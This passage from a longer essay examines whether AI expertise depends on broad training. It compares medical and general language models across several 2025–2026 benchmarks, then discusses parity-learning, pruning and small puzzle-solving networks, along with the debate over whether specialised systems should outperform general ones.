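An olympiad problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas patients leave out things that matter and mention things that don't. Medicine therefore looks more like translation, an open domain where a general model should have the advantage. Many developers have nevertheless trained general language models further on medical text. Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 have produced conflicting results about whether these specialised models are better than general ones, largely because they compare different things.

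### Why the benchmarks disagree

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 language models on 2,756 cases from four online communities where verified doctors answer medical questions. Software turned each doctor's advice into a list of criteria, with positive weights for things a good answer includes and negative weights for mistakes.

score = (total weight of the criteria that the answer meets) ÷ (total of the positive weights)

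Suppose an answer earns 8 points for identifying norovirus and 6 for advising the patient to drink fluids, and loses 7 for recommending antibiotics, which don't work on viruses. An answer that identifies the virus, omits the fluids and recommends antibiotics scores (8 − 7) ÷ 14 = 0.07. A total below zero counts as zero.

| Model | Type | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | General | 28.3% |
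| Baichuan M3 | Medical | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | General | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General | 6.4% |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical | 5.9% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that general models "consistently" outperform medical ones, probably because they are larger and have more varied training. "Consistently" is too strong, because although GPT-5.2 beat every medical model, the medical model Baichuan M3 came second among the models outside OpenAI's GPT series, well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Yan and colleagues also note that MedGemma 27B nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, and take it as a sign that medical training makes small models efficient. But Qwen3-14B, a general model about half MedGemma's size, scored more than twice as high.

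Small differences in these scores mean little because GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.54 with those of two physicians on a sample of 50 cases. The choice of marker can also change a score considerably. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on another medical benchmark, GPT-4.1 gave one model's answers 0.247 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave the same answers 0.420.

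In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that medical models outperform their general counterparts. They ran 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks and ranked them by a weighted win rate, which reflects how often a model beats the others. They then compared medical models with the general models they were built from. Google's MedGemma, for example, is a version of its general model Gemma 3. The table gives the win rates of both models at two sizes, on tasks that a program can mark without judging the quality of the writing.

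| Model | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 (general) | 0.321 | 0.461 |
| MedGemma (medical) | 0.378 | 0.502 |

Medical training raised the win rate by 0.057 for the small model and 0.041 for the large one. Greater size raised it by 0.140 for the general model and 0.124 for the medical one. Someone who compares each MedGemma with its own base will therefore conclude that specialising helps, while someone who compares the small MedGemma with the large Gemma will conclude that general models are better. Both are right about the models they compared, but only the first comparison isolates the effect of medical training, because the second also changes the model's size.

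Most of the evidence for general models in *LiveMedBench* comes from comparing models that differ in more than breadth. GPT-5.2 is broader than MedGemma, but it also differs in age, training method and, almost certainly, size. Any of these differences could explain its lead, so we can't attribute the lead to breadth.

The other pairs in *Medmarks* gave less clear results than the Gemma models. Baichuan M3 did slightly worse than its general base on the automatically marked tasks (0.598 against 0.603) but better on open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516), where language models judged the answers. Baichuan M2 beat its base, but it reasons in writing before it answers and its base doesn't, so the gain may have little to do with medicine. Warner and colleagues also give two sets of figures for AntAngelMed, one with a gain of 0.035 over its base and the other with almost none.

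### Where medical training stops helping

Ren and colleagues compared 13 medical models with the general models they were built on, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters. On eight existing benchmarks, most of them made up of exam questions, 12 of the 13 beat their base models. The exception's published weights seem to have been faulty.

They then built MR-Bench from the records of 1,000 hospital admissions. In one task, the model is given a patient's diagnoses, history, allergies and part of the prescription list, and picks the missing drugs from eight options. Many of the wrong options interact dangerously with the right one. In the other task, it picks the procedures the patient had. The answer key is what the hospital did, which won't always have been the best treatment.

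| Model | Existing benchmarks | MR-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B (general) | 0.440 | 0.371 |
| MedGemma 4B, built on it | 0.516 | 0.269 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (general) | 0.546 | 0.404 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, built on it | 0.584 | 0.410 |
| m1-7B, built on it | 0.598 | 0.391 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (general) | 0.515 | 0.285 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, built on it | 0.578 | 0.373 |
| Qwen3-8B (general, with no medical version) | 0.660 | 0.436 |

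MedGemma went from beating its base model to trailing it by ten percentage points. The drop for m1 is small enough to be chance. Ten of the 13 medical models still beat their bases, but nine of those ten were built on a version of Llama, which itself did badly on the hospital records. The two HuatuoGPT models had the same kind of medical training, which raised Llama's score by 31% and Qwen's by 1.5%, but the model built on Qwen still scored higher.

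Ren and colleagues suspect that current medical training data, which come mostly from examinations or other language models, don't resemble real records closely enough. That would explain the uneven gains. It is less clear why MedGemma got worse, unless its medical training also damaged some of Gemma's existing abilities.

The untuned Qwen3-8B beat all 13 medical models on both measures, though it was no larger than most of them. A newer general model can therefore outperform an older one with medical training without being larger. The largest general models did better still on MR-Bench, where GPT-5 scored 0.641.

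Two other studies also found that the benefit of specialising depends on the task. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), MedGemma answered questions about Finnish patient records about as accurately as Gemma models of the same size. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models that handle images and text, using X-rays, tissue slides, photographs of skin and scans of the eye. As released, the medical models scored about 7 percentage points higher than related general models on questions about the images (95% confidence interval 1 to 12). Their lead in diagnosis was smaller and could have been due to chance.

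Zhong and colleagues then gave the general models some light training on each task, in some cases only fitting a simple classifier to the unchanged network's output. On one collection of chest X-rays, this raised the general models' average area under the curve, the measure from the pigeon experiment, from 0.50 (chance) to 0.85. Across the diagnostic tasks, the general models now beat the medical ones by 0.18, but the medical models had not received this extra training. The comparison is useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy a medical model or adapt a general one, but it is not a fair test of what medical training adds.

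After both kinds of model had the same practice on types of image that the medical models had seldom or never seen, the general models scored 0.05 higher in diagnosis and 0.06 higher in answering questions. The first difference could be due to chance, and the second is barely statistically significant. These results only weakly suggest that specialising makes a model less adaptable.

### Products made for doctors

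Doctors usually use language models through products, which may add a search of the medical literature, references and safety checks. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), practising US physicians compared answers to real clinical questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written them. They rated OpenEvidence, a specialised tool, above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 for accuracy, usefulness, completeness and sources.

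Zhong and colleagues cite the opposite result from Vishwanath and colleagues, who found that general models outperformed specialised clinical tools on several kinds of test, including real clinical queries.

The source of the questions may partly explain such disagreements. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* took its questions from OpenEvidence itself. It mentions an earlier study that favoured general models and took its questions from a company's version of ChatGPT. People probably bring each tool the questions they have found it good at, so each study's questions may have given an advantage to the kind of tool they came from.

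Even if OpenEvidence is better, that would be weak evidence about breadth, because the difference could come from a good literature search, which a general model can also do. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) also notes that there is no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently do better than general ones in daily practice.

### The breadth that medical models inherit

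None of these comparisons tests whether a medical expert needs a broad base, because the medical models all have one. All six in *Medmarks* and all 13 in Ren and colleagues' study started as general models and were then fine-tuned, meaning that further training on medical text adjusted what they had already learned. MedGemma, for example, was built from Gemma, which had already been trained on a great deal of text about non-medical subjects such as playpens and mortgages.

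Comparing MedGemma with Gemma is therefore like comparing a doctor with an educated person who never went to medical school. It shows what medical training adds, but not whether a medical model needs broad training first, because both models had it. Comparing MedGemma with GPT-5.2 doesn't settle this either, because both are broad systems, and GPT-5.2 is also larger and newer.

Fine-tuning may erode some of a model's broad knowledge, as MedGemma's result on the hospital records suggests. But nobody has shown that fine-tuning removes most of it, and a model that had lost its everyday knowledge would probably have trouble reading a patient's account of an accident. A medical model would be evidence that broad knowledge is unnecessary only if it had never had that knowledge.

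### Models that read only medicine

A few models fit that description better, though the best known are several years old. In 2020 researchers at Microsoft trained PubMedBERT from scratch on abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. Earlier medical models had started from BERT, a general model whose vocabulary split the drug name "naloxone" into four fragments. PubMedBERT's own vocabulary kept many such words whole. *PRISM-Consult* (2025) reports that this approach did better on several benchmarks than continuing to train a general model.

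Training on general text was unnecessary for those tasks, and perhaps even a slight handicap. But a student can do tasks such as finding the names of diseases and drugs in a sentence, so doing them well does not make PubMedBERT an expert in the sense relevant here.

Stanford's BioMedLM, with 2.7 billion parameters, comes closer because it was pretrained only on PubMed abstracts and articles. After fine-tuning on exam questions, it answered 57.3% of a set from Indian medical entrance exams correctly. Each question had four options, so this is far better than guessing, though far below what anyone would want from a doctor. On the same set, Ren and colleagues recorded 56.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 66.5% for Qwen3-8B, both general models well over twice its size. The comparison slightly favours BioMedLM because it had practised on similar questions, but it still roughly matched a fairly recent general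 model.

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that models with 345 million parameters, pretrained on clinical text, substantially outperformed much larger general models on tasks involving hospital notes. However, the small models had been trained on each task, while the general models were given only instructions and a few examples. General models have also improved greatly since then.

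Recent examples are scarce. *The Word and the Way* (2026) compares ways of pretraining small German models for medical documents, so people still see a use for specialised models. Among larger models, the nearest case is probably Baichuan-M1, which its Chinese developers described in 2025 as trained from scratch with a focus on medicine, though Ren and colleagues list it among models that continue the training of a general one. Its 20 trillion tokens of training data mixed general and medical text, so its training was broad even if it didn't start from a general model.

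Developers have practical reasons to do this. They can download a capable general model for free, while training a new one on medical text alone would be expensive and would probably produce a model that is worse at conversation. The lack of a modern expert trained only on medicine may therefore mean either that such an expert is impossible or that nobody has had a good reason to build one.

Even PubMed covers some everyday life. Its case reports describe people who fall off ladders, swallow coins and stop taking their tablets because they feel better. A model trained on it is much narrower than Gemma but much broader than AlphaGeometry. If such a model became an expert, one could fairly ask how much common sense it had learned in training.

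### What examinations leave out

An exam question describes a patient whom someone has already examined, much as the case summaries did for MYCIN, and it usually lists the possible answers. Ren and colleagues found that many widely used questions are incomplete because they refer to an image the model never receives.

Doctors have to notice what information is missing and ask for it. Yan and colleagues report that even the strongest models frequently gave advice without first asking for information they needed. GPT-4.1 sorted the 100 worst answers from each of several leading models and attributed 35% to 48% of the failures to neglect of the patient's own details, and very few to missing medical facts. A model might, for instance, recommend the standard treatment to someone whose other illness rules it out. Most of these models were general ones, so broad training evidently doesn't guarantee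 that a model will avoid such mistakes.

Doctors also have to judge research. *CareMedEval dataset* (Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues, 2025) uses 534 questions from exams in which French medical students read a scientific article and assess it. One is about the main limitation of a trial of blood plasma for severe Covid-19. For each question, models had to mark every correct option out of five and no wrong ones. No general or biomedical model did this for more than half of the questions, and those about statistics and the limits of a study were among the hardest. In psychiatry, *PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) found that models had substantial weaknesses in following up a patient over several exchanges and in planning long-term care.

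The most realistic comparison with doctors comes from simulated consultations. Ren and colleagues single out the work on AMIE, a Google system that holds diagnostic conversations by text and chooses its own questions. In a study published in 2025, actors playing patients in 159 scenarios consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care doctors by text, without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 aspects of the consultation. The doctors were at a disadvantage, because they seldom consult strangers by text and couldn't examine the patients or hear their voices.

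AMIE too began as a general language model, so its success doesn't show whether a medical model needs broad training. Researchers could give the same test to a model trained only on medical text. It would have to understand an actor who says his chest has felt tight since he carried his daughter's wardrobe upstairs, and work out whether to ask about his heart or his shoulder.

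## Experiments that vary how broadly a network is trained

Building a medical model of that kind would be expensive, but researchers can study much the same question with tasks small enough that a network trains in an hour or less. They train some networks on the target task alone and others on a wider set of tasks, then count how many of each learn the target task. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, did this and found a task that their networks learned only with the wider training.

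### A task that networks learn through its parts

The parity of a group of bits (digits that are 0 or 1) is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A network receives a string of bits and has to output the parity of certain bits in it, without being given their positions.

The string begins with a few control bits, and the rest are task bits. Each control bit has its own group of task-bit positions. In an atomic task, only one control bit is on, and the answer is the parity of its group. In a composite task, several are on, and the answer is the parity of all their groups combined.

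Suppose there are two control bits, A and B, and the six task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 1. A's group is the first and fourth bits, and B's is the second and sixth.

| Control bits that are on | Bits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |

The third and fifth bits never matter. The composite answer also follows from the two atomic answers, because the parity of 0 and 1 is 1.

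The main experiment had four control bits and 64 task bits. Each control bit had its own group of four task bits, so the composite task, with every control bit on, depended on 16 task bits. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 neurons each. Forty networks trained on an equal mixture of the composite task and its four atomic tasks, and 27 of them learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, most of these within 200 million. None of the 40 networks that trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion. Only a fifth of the mixture was composite, so if the limit counts every sample, the 27 successful networks trained on far fewer examples of the composite task than the networks that trained on it alone.

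Parity is hard to learn because partial knowledge earns nothing. Someone who knows 15 of the 16 relevant bits still has only an even chance of giving the right answer. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) gives a rough rule for how much data a network needs to learn the parity of *k* bits out of *d*:

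samples ≈ *d*^(*k* − 1)

With 64 bits, this comes to about 260,000 samples for a group of 4 and about 10²⁷ for a group of 16. The second figure is only a rough guide, because the rule leaves out constant factors and assumes that *k* is small, but 2 billion samples is far below it.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the networks with mixed training computed the four atomic parities in the first hidden layer and combined them in the second. If so, a network only has to learn parities of four bits, first for each group and then for the four results. The networks learned the atomic tasks before the composite one, which fits this explanation.

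The account is probably incomplete. A network with one hidden layer has no second layer to combine the results, yet 19 of 40 such networks learned the composite task, though more slowly. With 361 neurons in that layer, which gave the network about as many parameters as the two-layer version, 16 of 40 learned it. So depth made learning faster, and size alone doesn't explain the difference. But the atomic tasks must also help in some other way, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. Perhaps they help the network find the 16 bits that matter among the 64, which is a large part of the difficulty.

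Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, offer a more general rule for when a network learns a skill:

time to learn ∝ (difficulty, given what the network can already do) ÷ (share of examples that need the skill)

For instance, a network that can already square a number has a much easier way to compute *x*⁸, because squaring three times gives the eighth power. In the parity experiment, training on the composite task alone devoted every example to that task but left it extremely difficult. Adding the atomic tasks cut its share of the examples to a fifth but reduced its difficulty by a much larger factor.

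Networks can sometimes learn a task without first learning its parts. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on small tasks, some of which built on the answers to others. When examples of the larger tasks were only slightly more common than examples of their parts, the networks learned the parts first. When the larger tasks were five times as common, the networks learned most of them directly. Learning the parts first seems to be essential only when the whole task is too hard to learn directly.

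### What kind of breadth helped

The wider training in the parity experiment added just four tasks, each a piece of the target task, much as a medical student learns to read blood tests and X-rays before making a diagnosis. The result supports the claim that some skills are practically out of reach without simpler skills beneath them. The experiment did not test the effect of adding tasks that aren't pieces of the target, which is what most of human thought would be.

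Partly worked solutions may be able to replace even this kind of breadth. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* describes a chain of three-bit parities in which each answer depends on the one before. If the trainer reveals part of the worked solution, the network has to learn only a two-bit parity, which takes much less data. The trainer can therefore provide the intermediate steps without adding other tasks.

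Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects as strong. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) found something similar in a more realistic setting, where robots had to carry out several subtasks in a row. After training on a small share of the possible combinations, the robots succeeded in only 0.4% of attempts at the others. One demonstration of each combination then raised this to 54.7%, while robots trained from scratch on the same total budget did much worse. The early training had evidently taught the robots the subtasks, but not which ones to perform when the instructions were new. Here too, the useful training was on parts of the task.

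Michaud and colleagues also remark that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad corpus of text. That was true of the driverless taxis Waymo was running in Phoenix in 2020, though Waymo researchers have since built EMMA, an experimental driving model based on Gemini.

### Cutting a general network down to size

If breadth is needed only for learning, it might be possible to discard it afterwards. Shebalin kept composing after he had lost much of his language, and one can look for the same thing in a network by pruning it, which means removing parts and seeing what it can still do. Michaud and colleagues gave each neuron a score for the target task:

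score = |average error without the neuron − average error with it|

They removed the neurons with the lowest scores first, then trained what was left a little more on the target task.

They first tried this on networks that had learned two separate families of parity tasks. They wanted to keep the composite task of one family and remove that of the other, but many neurons were used for both. In some networks, even when they pruned as much as they could without losing the first skill, a little retraining partly restored the second. In other trials, before pruning, they trained the network on the skill they wanted to keep, with a penalty that pushed the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero. They could then remove more neurons, and the unwanted skill did not come back.

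In the next test, the narrow task was to recognise the even digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The general network had 2,400 hidden neurons and recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. Michaud and colleagues compared pruning this network with training a small one from scratch and with distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. Pruning generally needed fewer neurons and fewer examples than either alternative to reach 97% accuracy on the even digits. It was also the only method that consistently reached 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

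They then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion parameters, to predict the text of Python programs. With the same amount of new Python data and the same final model size, pruning again did better than distillation or training from scratch. But Llama had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, presumably including a lot of Python. The pruned model may have done better because it had been trained on more Python, rather than because its training was broad. The experiment gives stronger evidence that pruning is efficient for someone who already has a general model.

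After some further training, Llama models pruned at random also did about as well as models pruned by removing the lowest-scoring parts. In one comparison, the model pruned by score returned to Llama's original error of about 1.3, when the randomly pruned model's error was 1.301. Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama has no separate set of "Python" neurons.

The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Measuring the effect of removing every part of Llama would have taken too long, so they estimated it. For neurons, the logarithms of the estimated and measured effects had a correlation of 0.80. But they also removed some of the channels that carry information between layers, and for these the correlation was 0.05. Choosing channels by such a score is little better than choosing them at random, so it isn't surprising that the two methods gave similar results.

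Michaud and colleagues did not tune the training settings for their language models, which would probably have done better if they had, and they say a more sophisticated pruning method might separate skills more cleanly. They also never tested the digit and Python models outside their domains. The pruned Llama may still be able to complete ordinary English sentences, which would make it a smaller general model rather than a narrow one, so the experiment doesn't yet show that skill at Python survives the loss of everything else.

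### Small networks that solve hard puzzles

Some networks learn difficult tasks without any broad training. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network developed at Samsung that has only two layers and learns puzzles from about a thousand examples. The network keeps a current answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It revises the notes six times, using the puzzle and the current answer, and then uses the notes to revise the answer. It repeats this cycle three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. Training compares its answer with the correct solution after each round, so it learns to improve an answer that is partly wrong.

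One version trained on 1,000 very hard Sudokus, each shuffled in 1,000 ways that preserve the rules. It then solved 87.4% of 423,000 new puzzles. Other versions learned to find the shortest path through large mazes and to solve puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet created. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

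The table gives the percentages that Jolicoeur-Martineau reports. Attention is the mechanism that transformers use to relate different parts of their input.

| System | Parameters | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny Recursive Model, with attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Tiny Recursive Model, without attention | 5 million (Sudoku), 19 million (others) | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |
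| DeepSeek R1 (general) | 671 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini-high (general) | not published | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 3.0 |

The Sudoku, maze and ARC versions are separate networks, so the one trained on Sudoku can't do mazes. Enlarging the network to four layers, with fewer revisions, lowered accuracy on Sudoku from 87.4% to 79.5%, probably because a larger network can more easily memorise a thousand training examples.

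The general models in the table date from early 2025, and newer ones are much better at ARC. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of ARC-AGI-2, and 54% with added software that checks and revises its answers. People are better still at the original puzzles, on which two testers scored 97% and 98%. The Tiny Recursive Model is therefore not an expert at ARC. It is good at Sudoku, but so is a short conventional program that tries digits and backs up when it gets stuck. The model is useful here as evidence about learning, because it acquired a difficult skill from only a small amount of data about that skill.

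Sudoku may be easier to learn this way than a 16-bit parity because it gives more feedback. In training, a grid with 70 of its 81 cells right scores better than one with 40 right, so the network can improve gradually.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, goes even further. It has 76,000 parameters and trains on one puzzle at a time, with no other data, for about 20 minutes each. It looks for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids, since a short description has to capture the rule behind them. According to Chollet and colleagues, it solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 test set.

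People still give these systems some general knowledge. ARC assumes what Chollet and colleagues call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object and simple counting, which children typically have before the age of four. The Tiny Recursive Model's designers supplied a small, specific part of this common sense before the network attempted the tests. They trained it on recoloured and rotated copies of the puzzles, which taught it that a rule usually still holds after such changes.

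### What the puzzle solvers can't do

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues examined a public version of the Tiny Recursive Model that scored 40% on 400 puzzles by attempting 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote. With a single attempt at each puzzle, it scored 29.25%.

The model also receives a label that identifies each puzzle. When the researchers replaced the labels with blank or random ones, the score fell to zero, even though the grids were the same. This is probably because the model had trained on the example pairs from these puzzles (though not on the answers it had to find), and the label let it use what it had learned about each one. The model would need further training before it could attempt a new ARC puzzle, which a person can attempt straight away.

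The repeated revision that gives the model its name mattered little on ARC, where accuracy rose only from 38.25% after the first step to 40.5% at the end. It mattered more on Sudoku, where Jolicoeur-Martineau found that adding revisions raised accuracy from 63.2% to 87.4%.

The model's predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, also learned from about a thousand examples without earlier training, according to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026). Ren and Liu (2026) found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that it could fail on a Sudoku puzzle with only one empty cell. Anyone who knows the rules can fill in that cell, so the network evidently hadn't learned them the way a person does. Ren and Liu conclude that it seems to be guessing rather than reasoning.

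This is the kind of brittleness McCarthy described in MYCIN, but here no fact about the outside world matters. Common sense would help only in the weak sense of noticing, as a person does, when a problem is easy. Ren and Liu's remedies are all specialised: more varied training puzzles, several attempts at slightly altered versions of a puzzle, and combining several stages of the network's training.

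### Changing the mixture of general and specialised text

Puzzles and parities are closed domains, so experiments on them provide little evidence about whether a model needs general text to become good at something like medicine. One could test this by holding the specialised text fixed and varying how much general text the model is trained on.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, come fairly close to this kind of experiment. They trained small language models on 4 billion tokens each, of which 4 million came from one target domain (mathematics, computer code or following instructions) and the rest from general web text. The usual practice is to train on all the general text first and finish with the target domain. They found that mixing some general text into the final stage improved the model's predictions in the target domain, even though that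 text was less relevant.

They measured the gain by how much more specialised data the usual method would have needed to do as well. It would have needed up to 1.87 times as much, and 1.09 times as much for code. The method also made an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 4.5% better at navigating websites and 2% better at answering questions in Basque.

All of these models were trained on nearly 4 billion tokens of general text, so the experiment varied the timing of that text, not its presence. The benefit also disappeared or became much smaller in mathematics, code and instructions when the models were trained on some of the target data earlier. The problem may therefore have been the abrupt change of material at the end of training rather than a lack of breadth.

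*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) supports this explanation. It compared models trained only on general text before fine-tuning with models whose early training included a small percentage of text from the target domain. Making the early training slightly less general in this way improved performance in that domain after fine-tuning by more than using a larger model or additional general text did.

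Adding breadth within a field doesn't reliably help either. *Climate-ModernBERT* (2026) trained a general model further on text about climate change. Academic papers gave the best results, and adding broader sources brought no improvement and sometimes made the model worse. Text helped when it resembled the task. Artificially generated text raised the score on one test by 2.4 points and lowered it on another by 3.9.

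These results count against the idea that more breadth always makes a better specialist. But every model in these three comparisons had a large general base, as the fine-tuned medical models did, so the comparisons don't show how a model would do without one.

### Whether limited resources favour specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue on theoretical grounds that specialized systems should outperform general ones. In their view, a system has limited energy, memory and training, and whatever it uses for one task is unavailable for another. They expect that a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will be worse at proteins than AlphaFold, unless it contains a separate specialist for them.

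They even regard people as specialists. Evolution adapted us to survive in the physical world, and we feel general because we can't perceive what we are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but he is bad at chess compared with computers. If they are right, even a foundation as broad as human thought is a particular collection of abilities, and it would be surprising if every possible expert needed that one.

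Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that they were confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis thinks the brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both could be right about the brain without settling what a chess player needs, because playing chess may use very little of the brain's ability to learn.

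Part of their case rests on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no method of learning is best for every problem. Suppose a program sees three bits and has to predict a fourth. After 1 1 1 it might predict another 1, but 1110 and 1111 are both possible. If we count them equally, predicting 1 is right half the time, and so is predicting 0. The same is true after any other three bits, so across all 16 strings no method does better than guessing.

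Real problems are not spread evenly over all mathematically possible ones, so a program designed on the assumption that patterns continue may do well with bus timetables, tumours and proteins. The theorem rules out a system that is best at every imaginable problem, but it doesn't show that a system with all ordinary human abilities must be worse than a specialist at any one of them.

The argument from limited resources is stronger, but it assumes that tasks have little in common. In the parity experiment, networks learned the composite task when they spent four-fifths of their training on other tasks, but not when they spent all of it on the composite task. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, but point out that it can hurt when the tasks compete for the same parts of a network. How much two tasks share has to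 be measured. For example, QUEEN beat much larger general models at chess, while the leading translation systems were general ones.

They also recommend that systems learn generic knowledge first, from large amounts of unlabelled data, and specialise afterwards. This is consistent with their other advice because the two apply to different stages. A broad base may be the quickest way to acquire a new skill, which is why they want to judge systems by how fast they learn, but a specialist may still perform the skill best. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) gives this combination some support. Its method starts with shared general training and then trains separate models on different parts of the data. For models with 2.7 billion parameters, dividing the data into 64 domains worked best, although 4 or 16 sometimes did nearly as well.

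### Many circuits or one algorithm

If specialists can inherit skills from a general model, it matters how the general model's skills are organised. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. A general model may contain many separate circuits, each doing a particular job, in which case it should be possible to copy the circuits for Python into a small model and leave out the rest. Or its abilities may come from a single algorithm that it applies to everything, and then a narrow system as strong as a general one might be very hard to make.

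The pruning experiments don't distinguish between these. Skills were spread over many neurons and mixed together, but separate circuits can share neurons. The penalty that removed the network's ability to do one family of parity tasks and spared the other shows that skills can share neurons without sharing an algorithm, at least in a very small network.

Minniti and colleagues lean towards the view that a network learns many circuits. They treat a network as a collection of reusable units acquired one after another. Their model, built from such units, reproduced much of the behaviour of a transformer trained to turn numerals into English words. But their method assumes that the network learns in separate units, and naming numbers divides naturally into parts, such as the words for tens and hundreds.

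Chollet and colleagues offer evidence from much larger models. They argue that today's general systems reason well only in fields that their training data cover sufficiently, whereas human reasoning depends less on knowledge of the field. We would expect this limit from a store of separate skills, and it resembles Kilov's account of human experts. But a single algorithm that needs facts to work on could have the same limit, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

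Narrow expertise may depend on some of the rest of human thought, but not all of it. Minniti and colleagues imagine a language model with a few widely used abilities, such as recognising a noun phrase, and many rare ones built on top of them, such as finding a particular kind of error in a program. A Python specialist would then need the abilities that programming relies on, including some that also serve other fields, but not those that only serve cookery or law.

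A single algorithm would be a bigger obstacle to building narrow systems, but it would not confirm the strong form of the dependence claim. A specialist would need the whole algorithm, which might amount to a general ability to learn or reason, but it would not need everything people have found out by using that ability.

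## How to design a test, and what each design can show

Few of the studies described so far were designed to test whether an expert needs a broad base. DeepMind wanted to predict protein structures, and IBM wanted to beat Kasparov. Their successes are useful evidence, but an experiment designed to test this question could rule out explanations they leave open. Researchers can choose among six designs. In each, the result is positive if an expert manages without breadth, and negative if it doesn't.

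### One expert without breadth

The simplest design is to look for a single expert that lacks breadth, such as AlphaFold. Researchers may forget to test what such a system can do outside its domain, because AlphaFold doesn't need that test. They would need to run it on a language model trained only on medical research.

Finding one expert without breadth would refute the strong form of the dependence claim, but failing to find one proves very little. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Questionable necessity effects on creativity in the workplace*, point out that to prove all swans are white, one would have to observe every swan. Likewise, proving that every expert needs breadth would require examining every possible expert, including machines nobody has built. Supporters of the strong form therefore need another kind of evidence, such as a theory that explains why narrow systems fail and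 correctly predicts where the next one will.

### Abilities that come apart in both directions

IH, the patient with semantic dementia, could do multi-digit arithmetic after losing the meaning of most everyday words. This is a dissociation in only one direction, so arithmetic and word meaning may still rely on the same damaged system, with arithmetic demanding less of it. As Chater and Ganis (1991) point out, a system working at half capacity might be adequate for one task but not another.

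A second patient, who understood words but could no longer do arithmetic, would complete a double dissociation and rule this explanation out. Suppose that both abilities depend on a single capacity, and that neither gets worse as the capacity grows. Then IH must have more of it than the second patient, because IH is better at arithmetic, and also less, because IH is worse with words, which is impossible. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) gives essentially this proof for measures of visual awareness.

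A double dissociation therefore refutes the idea that one general ability drives both skills, but it doesn't show that the brain has a separate part for each. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater argues that one can't infer separate modules from such evidence, and *Systemic neuropsychology* notes that double dissociations can also arise in networks whose functions are spread over many units.

The two abilities may also share a base. Suppose arithmetic needs the base and a skill with numbers, while understanding words needs the base and a vocabulary. If one patient loses the vocabulary and the other loses the skill with numbers, we get a double dissociation even though both abilities depend on the base. To show that arithmetic doesn't need the base, we would have to find someone who has lost the base but can still do arithmetic.

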